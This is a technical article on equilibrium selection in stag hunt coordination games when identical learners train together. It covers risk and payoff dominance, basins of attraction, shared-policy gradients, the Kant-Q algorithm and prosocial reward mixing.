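# Equilibrium selection in stag hunts and coordination games under symmetric learning

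## The stag hunt and what it means to learn symmetrically

A stag hunt is a game for two players in which both do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does worst of all. It is a coordination game, which means that each player wants to match what the other does. If both cooperate or both play safe, neither gains by switching alone. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the rules do not determine which one occurs. Game theorists call the problem of working this out equilibrium selection.

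In symmetric learning, the players are identical learning programs, such as one program training against a copy of itself or several running the same algorithm side by side. Both stable outcomes give these learners equal payoffs, so symmetry alone gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. The question is which of the two they reach through training.

### The story and the payoffs

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1754) about how early humans might have hunted together. Each man in a party hunting a deer understood that he had to keep to his post, but if a hare ran past, he chased it and worried little that his companions lost their prey. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) noted that the story doesn't specify payoffs and supplied some. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag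 alone is worth nothing. He found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row. He also allowed for a variation in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, because nobody then competes for the hare.

Four letters represent the payoffs in all these versions. The table shows the row player's payoffs, with numbers from a running example that includes Skyrms's variation.

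| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **I play stag** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **I play hare** | c = 3 | d = 2 |

The game is a stag hunt when a > c ≥ d > b. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) use the same ordering, with different letters, in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. If the partner plays stag, stag yields 4 and hare yields 3. If the partner plays hare, hare yields 2 and stag yields 0. The two mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, because the lone stag hunter would gain 2 by switching to hare.

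In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the only obstacle to it is doubt about whether the partner will cooperate. It is not an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the partner does.

### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and the threshold

Game theorists rank the two equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance, which Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) state in these same four letters in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. The payoff-dominant equilibrium pays every player more than the other does. In a stag hunt that is always "both play stag", because a exceeds d. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a partner who plays each action with probability one half. Stag is risk-dominant when a − c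 exceeds d − b.

The second criterion is a special case of a more useful quantity. Let p be the probability that the partner plays stag. Then

- stag earns pa + (1 − p)b on average;
- hare earns pc + (1 − p)d on average.

Stag is the better reply when the first amount exceeds the second. Collecting terms gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b), and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = (d − b) / (a + d − b − c).

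A player should hunt stag if the partner's probability of doing so is above p*, and hare if it is below. In the running example, p* = 2/(4 + 2 − 0 − 3) = 2/3. If the partner is equally likely to choose either action, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, although both players would be better off at the stag equilibrium. At exactly p = 2/3 the two actions earn the same, so there is a third equilibrium in which both players randomise, choosing stag with probability 2/3. It is unstable because even a slight change in either player's behaviour gives the other a reason to abandon it.

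In the formula, a − c is what a player loses by deviating alone from the stag equilibrium, and d − b is what a player loses by deviating alone from the hare equilibrium. Here the losses are 1 and 2. The larger the loss, the more a player can doubt the partner and still do best by choosing that equilibrium's action. The payoffs b and c therefore matter even though nobody receives them at either equilibrium. If hare yielded 2 whatever the partner did, so that c fell from 3 to 2, p* would drop to 1/2 and neither equilibrium would be risk-dominant. Hare is risk-dominant in the example only because a hare hunter gets one extra unit when the partner hunts stag. If a rose to 6 instead, p* would be 2/5, and stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

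Skyrms gives a reason to study the stag hunt even when the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, with a probability of 0.6 after each round that another follows. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. With Skyrms's payoffs, the expected totals over the match are a = 7.5, b = 4, c = 7 and d = 5. These totals form a stag hunt, again with a threshold of 2/3, so repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium but defecting is still the safer choice.

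John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced both criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which aimed to identify a single rational solution for every game. Where the two criteria conflict, the book ranks payoff dominance first, arguing that rational players can count on each other to see their common interest. Harsanyi and Selten had some reservations about this ranking, and in a postscript they discussed an objection by Robert Aumann, who had asked whether the players could settle the matter by talking beforehand. Because c exceeds d, a player who intends to hunt hare still prefers a partner who hunts stag (3 against 2 in the example). Such a player would promise to hunt stag whatever they intended to do, so the promise carries no information.

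Harsanyi later dropped the ranking in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), where he sought the least risky equilibrium without comparing payoffs between equilibria. He measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, derived from this a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and took the most probable one as the solution.

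These are theories about players who reason, and a learning program need not reason about its partner. Risk dominance carries over to learners better than payoff dominance does, as a small change to the example shows. Adding 3 to whatever a player receives when its partner plays hare raises b to 3 and d to 5. This makes hare the payoff-dominant equilibrium (so the game is no longer a stag hunt) but leaves both differences, and therefore p*, unchanged. A learner that compares only its own two actions against a given partner would behave identically in the two games.

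### Ways for learners to be alike

Symmetry alone can settle some coordination problems. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two strangers who each name a colour. Each receives 12 points if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and nothing if they differ. Without a prior agreement, they cannot single out one of the three better colours, and guessing uniformly among them earns each player 4 points on average, so both do best to name red. Symmetry does not select between the pure equilibria of the stag hunt. Stag and hare have different payoffs, so the only symmetry is the one that swaps the players, and both pure equilibria respect it.

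The symmetry of the game is distinct from the symmetry of the learning process. Learning can be symmetric in several ways, which differ in how closely they link the learners.

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for play against either copies of the current agent or past versions of it. Symmetric self-play in the narrow sense uses only the current copy, so any change in the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action, also changes its partner's. Self-play earned its reputation in chess and Go, which are zero-sum games with perfect information, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games,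 but not in games in general. Equilibrium selection is also not a problem in two-player zero-sum games, since all equilibria are worth the same to each player. In a stag hunt, however, self-play can converge to the equilibrium with a payoff of 2 instead of the one with a payoff of 4.

Parameter sharing extends the idea to many agents by having them all act through one policy network. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical case. A single network estimates the value of each action for every agent and trains on random batches from a common store of all the agents' experiences, so each update mixes signals from the whole population. Agents may act differently because they see different surroundings, but agents that see the same thing follow the same policy. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*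 (2025) treats this as a possible drawback when agents need complex coordination, and recommends adding a unique identifier to each agent's observations. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such identifiers to let agents with common parameters take on different roles. Identifiers matter most in games whose good equilibria require players to act differently. In a stag hunt the players need to act alike, so a single shared policy can represent either equilibrium without identifiers.

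Independent learners run the same algorithm with separate parameters, and each treats the others as part of its environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this reactive training. The learning is symmetric because the learners share an algorithm, but they can still behave differently. Two learners may start from different random parameters, and even if they start from the same ones, they draw different actions by chance and their parameters diverge. If they settle on deterministic strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise one of them could still gain by changing its strategy.

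The loosest arrangement is a population whose members meet at random. Mohammadi and colleagues describe its state by the fraction of members who currently play stag. Every so often, one member reconsiders its action by comparing what each option would earn against a randomly drawn opponent. The fraction playing stag takes the place of p in the derivation above, so the same threshold applies.

### Two ways to learn from reward

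Most of the learners in question use one of two families of methods, and neither requires the agent to know the payoff table.

A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. After playing and observing its rewards, the agent shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that raises its expected reward, so actions with above-average rewards become more likely. In the running example, against a partner who plays stag with probability p, the expected reward is 4p for stag and 2 + p for hare, a difference of 3p − 2. As long as the update holds the partner's policy fixed, the agent becomes more likely to hunt stag when p is above 2/3 and less likely when p is below it.

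A Q-learning agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus a discounted estimate for the best action available next. In a one-round game there is no next action, so the target is just the reward, and each estimate approaches the average payoff of its action. If the partner plays stag three times in four, the estimates approach 3 for stag and 2.75 for hare; if the partner plays stag half the time, they approach 2 and 2.5. The agent mostly takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it acts at random so that it keeps updating the other estimate. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to compute the estimates instead of storing them in a list.

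A policy gradient learner changes its behaviour gradually, while a Q-learner switches when its value estimate for one action overtakes its estimate for the other. Neither computes p*, but p* affects both through their rewards, because it is the threshold in the partner's behaviour at which the action with the higher expected reward changes.

### Basins of attraction

For a single policy in self-play, the probability of playing stag fully describes the state of learning in the one-round game. This probability ranges from 0 (always hare) to 1 (always stag), and p* divides the range in two.

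```
always hare                             always stag
0 <---------------------- 2/3 ----------> 1
```

Suppose the policy starts by playing stag with probability 0.6. Its copy does the same, so stag earns 0.2 less than hare, and the update lowers the probability. At 0.5, stag earns 0.5 less. If the policy starts at 0.7 instead, stag earns 0.1 more than hare, so the update raises the probability, and by 0.8 the advantage is 0.4. In both cases, each update widens the payoff gap, until the policy always plays hare or always plays stag.

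An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that equilibrium. Here the hare basin covers two thirds of the line and the stag basin one third. The length of the hare basin is p*, so in a symmetric game with two actions the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. Peysakhovich and Lerer make the same connection, although one of their footnotes reverses the labels; hare is actually the risk-dominant equilibrium when p* is above one half. Changing p*, for example by giving each agent a share of its partner's reward, moves the boundary between the basins.

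The probability of ending at an equilibrium depends on where learning starts as well as on the length of that equilibrium's basin. A policy that initially chooses evenly between the two actions starts at 0.5. If it follows these average payoffs exactly, it always ends at hare, no matter how close to the boundary it started.

The policies of two independent learners can be plotted as a point in a square, with one policy along each side, instead of on a line. Peysakhovich and Lerer analyse this case for agents that best respond to their beliefs about their partners. If both start above p*, both hunt stag, each sees the other do so, and their confidence can only rise. If both start below, the same reasoning leads to hare. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. The same holds for policies. If one learner hunts stag with probability 0.9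 and the other with probability 0.5, the first faces a partner below the threshold and drifts towards hare, while the second faces a partner above it and drifts towards stag. The outcome then depends on which of them moves faster. With starting points spread evenly over the square, both learners begin above 2/3 in one ninth of cases and both begin below it in four ninths. In the remaining four ninths, one begins above and the other below, which never happens in self-play because both players always have the same policy.

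The population again moves along the line one member at a time. With 30 members, hunting stag has the higher payoff once more than 20 of them do it. Skyrms finds this discouraging for a group that already hunts hare, because hare still has the higher payoff when only a few members switch to stag, so a process that follows payoffs returns them to hare. Only a large enough run of mistakes can move the group across the boundary. If mistakes are rare but never stop, a population whose members compare average payoffs spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

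## Whether a shared policy follows each agent's own reward or the common reward

When one policy plays both hunters in a stag hunt, any change to it changes how both behave. The learning rule can update the policy as if only one hunter's behaviour would change, or it can update the policy to increase what the hunters earn when both change together. Both methods use a shared policy, but in the running example they lead from the same starting point to different equilibria.

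### The own-reward gradient

In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) asked what kind of equilibrium agents reach through parameter sharing when each collects its own reward. After a batch of play, the trainer computes a policy gradient update from each agent's own actions and rewards, then applies the average of these updates to the shared network.

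Let V(q, p) be the expected reward of an agent that follows policy q while all the others follow p. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, the expected update from this average is the derivative of V with respect to q alone, evaluated at q = p. The trainer would get the same expected update by starting all agents on the current policy, picking one at random and improving that agent's reward while the others stay fixed. Averaging over many agents reduces noise in the estimate but does not change its expected direction. All agents then receive the new policy, including the partners that were held fixed in the calculation.

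In the stag hunt, let q and p be probabilities of playing stag. The derivative of V with respect to q is the average reward of stag minus that of hare against a partner who plays stag with probability p, which is p(a − c) − (1 − p)(d − b). This own-reward gradient changes sign at p*. In the running example it is 3p − 2, the same gradient that a learner with a separate partner follows. Parameter sharing always keeps both hunters on the same side of p*, but it does not change p*.

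Vadori and colleagues define a shared equilibrium as a policy that no single agent could profitably abandon while the rest keep it. They prove that self-play gets within any chosen margin of one in finitely many steps, provided that some bounded measure of skill rises by a minimum amount with every sufficiently profitable change. The one-round stag hunt meets this condition if skill is the distance between the probability of hunting stag and p* = 2/3, because the only profitable changes lower that probability when it is below 2/3 and raise it when it is above. On this measure, always hunting hare scores 2/3 and always hunting stag scores 1/3. The theorem guarantees that self-play approaches an equilibrium, but not that it approaches the one with the higher reward.

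### The common-reward gradient

The common-reward objective is the average reward when everyone uses the same policy. Both hunters choose stag with probability p², and both choose hare with probability (1 − p)². With probability 2p(1 − p) they differ, and then one receives b and the other c. The objective is therefore

J(p) = a·p² + (b + c)·p(1 − p) + d·(1 − p)².

Its derivative is

J′(p) = 2(a + d − b − c)p − (2d − b − c),

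which is zero at

p = (2d − b − c) / (2(a + d − b − c)).

In the running example, J(p) = 3p² − p + 2 and J′(p) = 6p − 1, so the dividing point is 1/6 instead of 2/3.

| Probability of stag | Own-reward gradient (3p − 2) | Common-reward gradient (6p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| 1/6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The two updates move the policy in opposite directions from any starting point between 1/6 and 2/3, which covers half of the possible starting policies. From 0.5, the own-reward gradient leads to hare and a reward of 2, while the common-reward gradient leads to stag and a reward of 4.

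The common-reward dividing point is below 1/2 in every stag hunt. Because a exceeds c and d exceeds b, a + d − b − c is positive, so J is a U-shaped parabola whose lowest point is the dividing point. J is higher at p = 1, where it equals a, than at p = 0, where it equals d, so its lowest point must be closer to 0 than to 1. A policy that starts at 50/50 therefore always goes to the payoff-dominant equilibrium under the common-reward gradient, whereas under the own-reward gradient it goes to the risk-dominant one.

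J′ equals the own-reward gradient plus p(a − b) + (1 − p)(c − d), the rate at which a hunter's expected reward increases as its partner becomes more likely to hunt stag. The own-reward gradient omits this term because it holds the partner's policy fixed. In the running example, the term is 3p + 1, and adding it to the own-reward gradient, 3p − 2, gives J′ = 6p − 1.

In a training program, a single line of code can determine which reward the shared policy follows. If the trainer multiplies the adjustment for each agent's action by that agent's own reward, the policy follows the own-reward gradient. If it multiplies by the sum of both agents' rewards, the policy follows J′. At p = 0.5, the sum is 8 or 3 when an agent hunts stag, which averages 5.5, and 3 or 4 when it hunts hare, which averages 3.5, so stag is ahead by 2, as in the table. Using the average of the two rewards instead of the sum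 halves the step without changing its direction and is equivalent to a prosociality α of 0.5.

The two dividing points are (c − b)/(2(a + d − b − c)) apart. The gap grows with the difference between the two hunters' payoffs when they choose different actions. If b equals c, as in a team whose members always receive the same reward, the gap disappears and the two gradients always point the same way. In a stag hunt c is always greater than b, so the trainer's choice of reward can change which equilibrium the policy reaches.

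### When hare is still a local optimum

The common-reward gradient can lead to hare instead of stag. At p = 0 its value is b + c − 2d, which is negative when d exceeds (b + c)/2, as in the running example, where d is 2 and (b + c)/2 is 1.5. If both hunters rarely choose stag, then when one does, the other almost always chooses hare, and the pair's average reward falls from 2 to 1.5. Choosing stag together would raise it to 4, but this happens too rarely to compensate, so the gradient leads back to hare.

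Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a = 7.5, b = 4, c = 7 and d = 5, has the same threshold, p* = 2/3, but (b + c)/2 is 5.5, which is more than d. J′ is 3p + 1, which is positive everywhere, so the common-reward gradient favours stag from any start. Two stag hunts with the same p*, whose own-reward gradients have the same sign at every p, can therefore give different results under the common reward.

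A general theorem explains why hare can persist. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved that when team members receive the same payoff and use the same strategy, any local optimum among the shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the team's game. Suppose that one member could raise the team's payoff by switching to some action. If every member takes that action with a small extra probability δ, the chance that exactly one member switches is proportional to δ, while the chance that several do is at most proportional to δ². For small enough δ, the gain from a single switch outweighs any loss from several members switching, so the original strategy was not a local optimum.

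The theorem applies to the stag hunt if each hunter receives the average of their two rewards. Each then gets 4 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare and 1.5 if they differ. Hare is a local optimum of J and, as the theorem requires, an equilibrium of this averaged game, because switching alone reduces the payoff from 2 to 1.5. Giving the hunters separate policies at this point would not help them escape, because Emmons and colleagues show that, outside degenerate games, a deterministic local optimum remains one when players can change their strategies independently. Both hunters would have to make a large change at the same time.

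The same paper measures how often local search gets stuck. The researchers generated coordination games that give everyone a payoff between 0 and 100 for matching and between −100 and 0 for failing to match. They searched for the best shared strategy from random starting points. In games with two players and two actions, a single run of a standard optimiser found the best known solution 59% of the time. The replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which actions spread when their payoffs are above average, found it 58% of the time.

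The formula for the dividing point explains these figures. In such a game, the average payoff is about 67 for the better match, 33 for the worse match and −50 for a mismatch. This puts the dividing point at 0.42, so 58% of the line leads to the better equilibrium. With five players and five actions, single runs succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Keeping the best of ten runs raised the success rate to 99% or more in the smallest games and to at least 90% in the largest.

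Restarts may be hard to improve on in general. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium that respects a team game's symmetries is as hard as the general class of problems that gradient descent solves. But a stag hunt with two actions needs no search, because comparing a with d is enough.

### The action that everyone should take

In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2019) bases cooperation on each player asking which action it would like everyone to take, rather than whether it would gain by changing its action alone. If all players would choose the same action, everyone taking it is a simple Kantian equilibrium, named after Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will to be universal. Each player compares the common actions by its own payoff, so it need not care about anyone else.

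Roemer proves that this equilibrium is efficient in games where each player always benefits, or always suffers, when others do more. His example of the second kind is fishing on a common lake. Suppose some other pattern of fishing left somebody better off than the Kantian one and nobody worse off. If everyone else cut back to the level of the person who fishes least in that pattern, that person would face less competition and do even better, and so would prefer this common level to the Kantian one. But the Kantian level is by definition the best common level for everyone, so no such pattern can exist. In a stag hunt the result needs no proof, because a is the highest payoff in the game.

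The simple Kantian equilibrium maximises the same J as the common-reward gradient, but it is the best of all common policies, whereas the gradient compares only neighbouring ones. Hare can be a local optimum of J, but it is never the best common policy. This holds even if the hunters can randomise, because J is U-shaped and so is highest at one of its ends. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, proves a similar result for symmetric coordination games in which failing to match gives zero payoff, and shows that finding the best common randomised strategy is computationally intractable in symmetric games in general.

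Istrate discusses the objection that this way of choosing is what the philosopher Jon Elster has called magical thinking, because the player judges an action as if taking it would make everyone else take it too. The objection is reasonable when two people decide separately. But in self-play the assumption is true, because changing the shared policy changes what both hunters do.

### Kant-Q

Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) turned Roemer's question into a learning algorithm in *Kant-Q*. The agents learn independently, without knowing the payoffs or seeing one another's rewards or individual actions. Each agent has its own table, which starts from different random values. For every combination of a situation and an action, the table holds an estimate of the total reward that would follow if everyone took that action.

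1. Each agent chooses an action as an ordinary Q-learner does, with exploration rate ε.
2. It observes its own reward, the next situation and a match bit, which is 1 if all agents took the same action and 0 otherwise.
3. If the bit is 1, the agent makes the usual Q-learning update to its estimate for the action it took.
4. If the bit is 0, it changes nothing.

For an ordinary independent Q-learner, the average reward of an action changes as the other agents learn. Kant-Q avoids this by discarding every step on which the agents chose different actions. The remaining steps are samples from a problem with a single decision-maker choosing between "everyone plays stag" and "everyone plays hare". The other agents therefore affect how often Kant-Q updates an estimate, but not the value the estimate approaches.

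Standard results on Q-learning then imply that all the agents' tables converge to the same values, provided the agents keep updating every estimate with suitably shrinking step sizes. By Theorem 2 of the paper, taking the action with the highest of these values is a simple Kantian equilibrium. If that action is unique in every situation, every agent's preferred action settles on it after a finite time. If two actions tie, the agents may never come to prefer the same one. Istrate shows that when k players each choose at random among r equally good common actions, their expected payoff can fall by a factor of up to r^(k−1).

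Theorem 2 determines how Kant-Q behaves in a stag hunt, although Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test it on one. In the one-round game, the estimate for stag approaches a = 4 and the estimate for hare approaches d = 2. The payoffs b and c never enter an update, so p* has no effect. Suppose both agents initially prefer hare and act at random with probability ε = 0.5. Each then plays stag a quarter of the time, and both do so on one step in sixteen. Those steps raise the estimate for stag to 4, and both agents switch to it. Two ordinary Q-learners in the same position would average 1 from stag and 2.25 from hare, so they would stay with hare. Kant-Q reaches stag from any starting Q-table because a is greater than d in every stag hunt.

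The first experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. After 300,000 steps, the Kant-Q agents cooperated in every situation in all five runs. Ordinary independent Q-learners always defected and earned 1 per round. Friend-Q agents also defected, because each assumes that the others will help it reach its best outcome, which here is the payoff of 5 from defecting against a cooperator. In a stag hunt, each player does best when both hunt stag, so Friend-Q's assumption would lead to stag as well.

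Independent Q-learners that received the team's average reward also cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, averaging makes cooperation the better reply whether the partner cooperates (3 versus 2.5) or defects (2.5 versus 1). In the running example, hare is still the better reply to hare after averaging, so the same method could still end with both agents choosing hare.

The second experiment simulated a fishery. Each month every agent requests between 0 and 50 tons of fish, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 20 tons per agent. The lake collapses if less than one ton per agent remains. Under the best common policy, each agent takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, or 120 tons over a twelve-month test. The table shows results after a million training steps. An equality score of 1 means all agents caught the same amount.

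| Agents | Method | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Q-learning, own reward | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Q-learning, team reward (ε = 0.1) | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 1 | 20 | 0.61 |
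| 200 | Q-learning, own reward | 1 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 200 | Q-learning, team reward (ε = 0.1) | 1 | 20 | 0.74 |

Kant-Q fails when its agents explore independently because their actions almost never match. With eight possible catches and ε = 0.5, the chance that five agents all try the same action when none of them currently prefers it is about one in a million. Shared exploration solves this problem. The agents agree on a random seed before training, then all take the same random action at every training step, so every step is a match. They exchange no information while they play. When training ends, they stop exploring and take the actions with the highest estimates. The number of training steps needed grows very slowly with the number of agents.

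Shared exploration also makes the match bit redundant. If the bit is always 1, Kant-Q's update is the ordinary Q-learning update, and an independent Q-learner trained on the same common actions would learn the same Q-table. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the other methods only with independent exploration, so Kant-Q's success in the fishery is stronger evidence for the shared seed than for the new learning rule. The match bit did make the difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents explored independently.

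### Selecting an equilibrium or changing the objective

Kant-Q and the common-reward gradient both judge actions by a different criterion from a selfish learner's, so they arguably avoid equilibrium selection by changing the game. Roemer rejects this description of his own theory. He says that behavioural economics explains cooperation by adding motives such as fairness to people's preferences, whereas he leaves preferences alone and changes how people optimise. Istrate shows that the distinction is partly one of description, because a Kantian player behaves like one whose utility depends only on what would happen if everyone copied it. In the running example, that utility is 4 for stag and 2 for hare, whatever the partner does.

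Whether trained agents keep cooperating when they go back to learning from their own rewards depends on the game. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above is not a Nash equilibrium, so an agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. In the stag hunt, an agent that stops hunting stag reduces its payoff from 4 to 3. The Kantian objective is therefore needed only to get both agents to hunt stag, and selfish learning then keeps them there as long as they rarely explore. In a stag hunt, these methods select between equilibria of the original game, although they use a different objective to do it.

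Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, compared players who care about what would happen if others acted as they do with players who care about others' gains. They found that in coordination games the first concern can eliminate inefficient equilibria but the second cannot. The running example fits this finding, since hare remains an equilibrium when the hunters average their rewards but not when they judge each action as if both took it. The finding does not extend to every stag hunt. In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging eliminates hare because a hunter who switches from hare while the other does not raises the average from 5 to 5.5.

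### Partners that reason differently

Kant-Q assumes that the other agents also use it and cannot detect when they don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that an agent whose partner always defects never updates its estimate for cooperation, because it updates an action's estimate only when both agents choose that action. Its behaviour therefore depends on that estimate's initial value. In a stag hunt, an agent that has learned with a copy of itself that stag is worth 4 would never revise that estimate with a partner that always hunts hare, so it would keep hunting stag and earn 0 every round. An ordinary Q-learner would switch to hare and earn 2.

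A partner has less to gain from the other agent's persistent cooperation in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 5 against a cooperator and would earn only 3 by cooperating. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter earns 3 beside a stag hunter and could earn 4 by hunting stag too. A selfish partner that can still learn would therefore switch to stag, so the danger comes from partners whose behaviour is fixed.

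Roemer does not recommend that strangers ask the Kantian question. He considers Nash play rational in a game that truly happens only once and argues that Kantian reasoning depends on trust built through experience. He also describes conditional Kantians, who will, for example, recycle once they see that a large enough fraction of their neighbours do. Even a selfish player in a stag hunt has such a threshold, p*.

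Recognising the partner can substitute for trust. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* examines populations that contain both Kantian and Nash players. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about dividing money, Kantians do better as long as they can tell whom they are playing, and otherwise evolution favours the Nash players. In the stag hunt, stag hunters do better even if they cannot recognise one another, once their share of the population exceeds p*.

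Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest adding a test for Kantian partners and a best response to everyone else. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, get a similar result without a separate rule for selfish partners. Their players contribute to a public good, and a Kantian asks whether it would be better off if everyone multiplied their contribution by the same factor. If contributions are measured from zero, a selfish partner earns more than the Kantian. If they are measured from the amount a selfish player would give anyway, a selfish partner's contribution counts as zero, and multiplying it changes nothing. The Kantian then chooses its own best response, so nobody can take advantage of it. Two Kantians can still reach the efficient outcome.

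The same rule works in a stag hunt if the probability of hunting stag takes the place of the contribution. A Kantian then hunts hare when paired with a hare hunter, so it never hunts stag alone. But two Kantians who both hunt hare also satisfy the rule, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero. Sloev and Lianos resolve the same ambiguity in their public-good game by assuming that two Kantians choose the better of the two outcomes. In a stag hunt, that assumption would settle in advance which equilibrium the players reach.

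## Giving agents a share of each other's reward

Changing the reward that each agent learns from can also change where learning ends. Suppose an agent receives (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. Peysakhovich and Lerer call α the agent's prosociality. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight, and one with α = 1 learns only from its partner's reward. The agent still takes its partner's behaviour as given, as a selfish learner does. The two agents can have different values of α.

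### How the threshold falls

Mixing makes no difference when both hunters choose the same action, because their rewards are then equal. When they choose differently, the stag hunter's mixed reward is (1 − α)b + αc and the hare hunter's is (1 − α)c + αb. Stag is the better reply to a partner who hunts stag with probability p when

pa + (1 − p)[(1 − α)b + αc] > p[(1 − α)c + αb] + (1 − p)d.

Solving for p gives the threshold of a prosocial agent:

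p*(α) = (d − b − α(c − b)) / (a + d − b − c).

Mixing moves reward from one mismatched outcome to the other without changing their sum, so the denominator is the same as for a selfish agent. The threshold therefore falls linearly as α rises. In the running example, it is 2/3 − α.

| α | Reward for stag when partner plays hare | Reward for hare when partner plays stag | p*(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2/3 |
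| 1/6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In self-play, a policy that starts at 50/50 between stag and hare needs to put only slightly more than a sixth of the weight on its partner's reward to end at stag instead of hare.

At α = 0.5 the threshold is 1/6, the same as for the common-reward objective. The two thresholds are equal in every stag hunt. Because the game is symmetric, the term missing from the own-reward gradient equals the change in the partner's reward when the hunter becomes more likely to hunt stag. Weighting the partner's reward equally with the hunter's own restores this term.

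At α = 2/3 the threshold reaches zero, and stag is at least as good as hare whatever the partner does. In general this happens at

α* = (d − b) / (c − b).

The value of α* depends on how much more reward a hare hunter gets when its partner hunts stag instead of hare. In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, that difference is 2 and α* is 1/3. If a hare hunter gets the same reward whatever its partner does (c = d), then α* is 1, and an agent that keeps any weight on its own reward still prefers hare when its partner is certain to hunt hare.

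Peysakhovich and Lerer nevertheless advise against values above 0.5. An agent with α up to 0.5 gives up some of its own reward only if the pair's total reward rises. Above 0.5, it may do so even when the total falls. In the running example, if an agent switches to stag while its partner stays with hare, its own reward falls from 2 to 0 and its partner's rises from 2 to 3, so the total falls from 4 to 3. An agent with α above 2/3 would make that switch.

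### When one prosocial agent is enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove (Theorem 1) that the stag basin grows with the prosociality of either player, and that if either player's α is high enough, learning ends at stag from any start in which both actions have some probability. The proof has two steps. First, stag remains an equilibrium when rewards are shared because a is the highest payoff for both players, and a mismatch never becomes an equilibrium because the hare hunter would always gain by joining the stag hunt. Second, p*(α) falls as α rises and reaches zero at α*, which is never more than 1. The result extends to games with more than two actions if every pair of actions forms a stag hunt.

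Giving just one agent a share of its partner's reward can be enough, because the partner learns too. An agent with α above α* hunts stag more and more often whatever its partner does. In the running example, once it hunts stag more than two thirds of the time, stag is also the better reply for a selfish partner.

A single agent with α = 0.5 can have the same effect if it becomes likely enough to hunt stag before its partner becomes too likely to hunt hare. Suppose it is paired with a selfish learner and both start at 50/50. The prosocial agent's gradient is 3p − 0.5, or 1 at the start, while the selfish agent's is 3p − 2, or −0.5. The prosocial agent therefore initially moves towards stag twice as fast as its partner moves towards hare. If both change their probabilities in proportion to these gradients, the selfish agent's probability of hunting stag falls only to about 0.46 before the prosocial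 agent's passes 2/3, and then it starts to rise.

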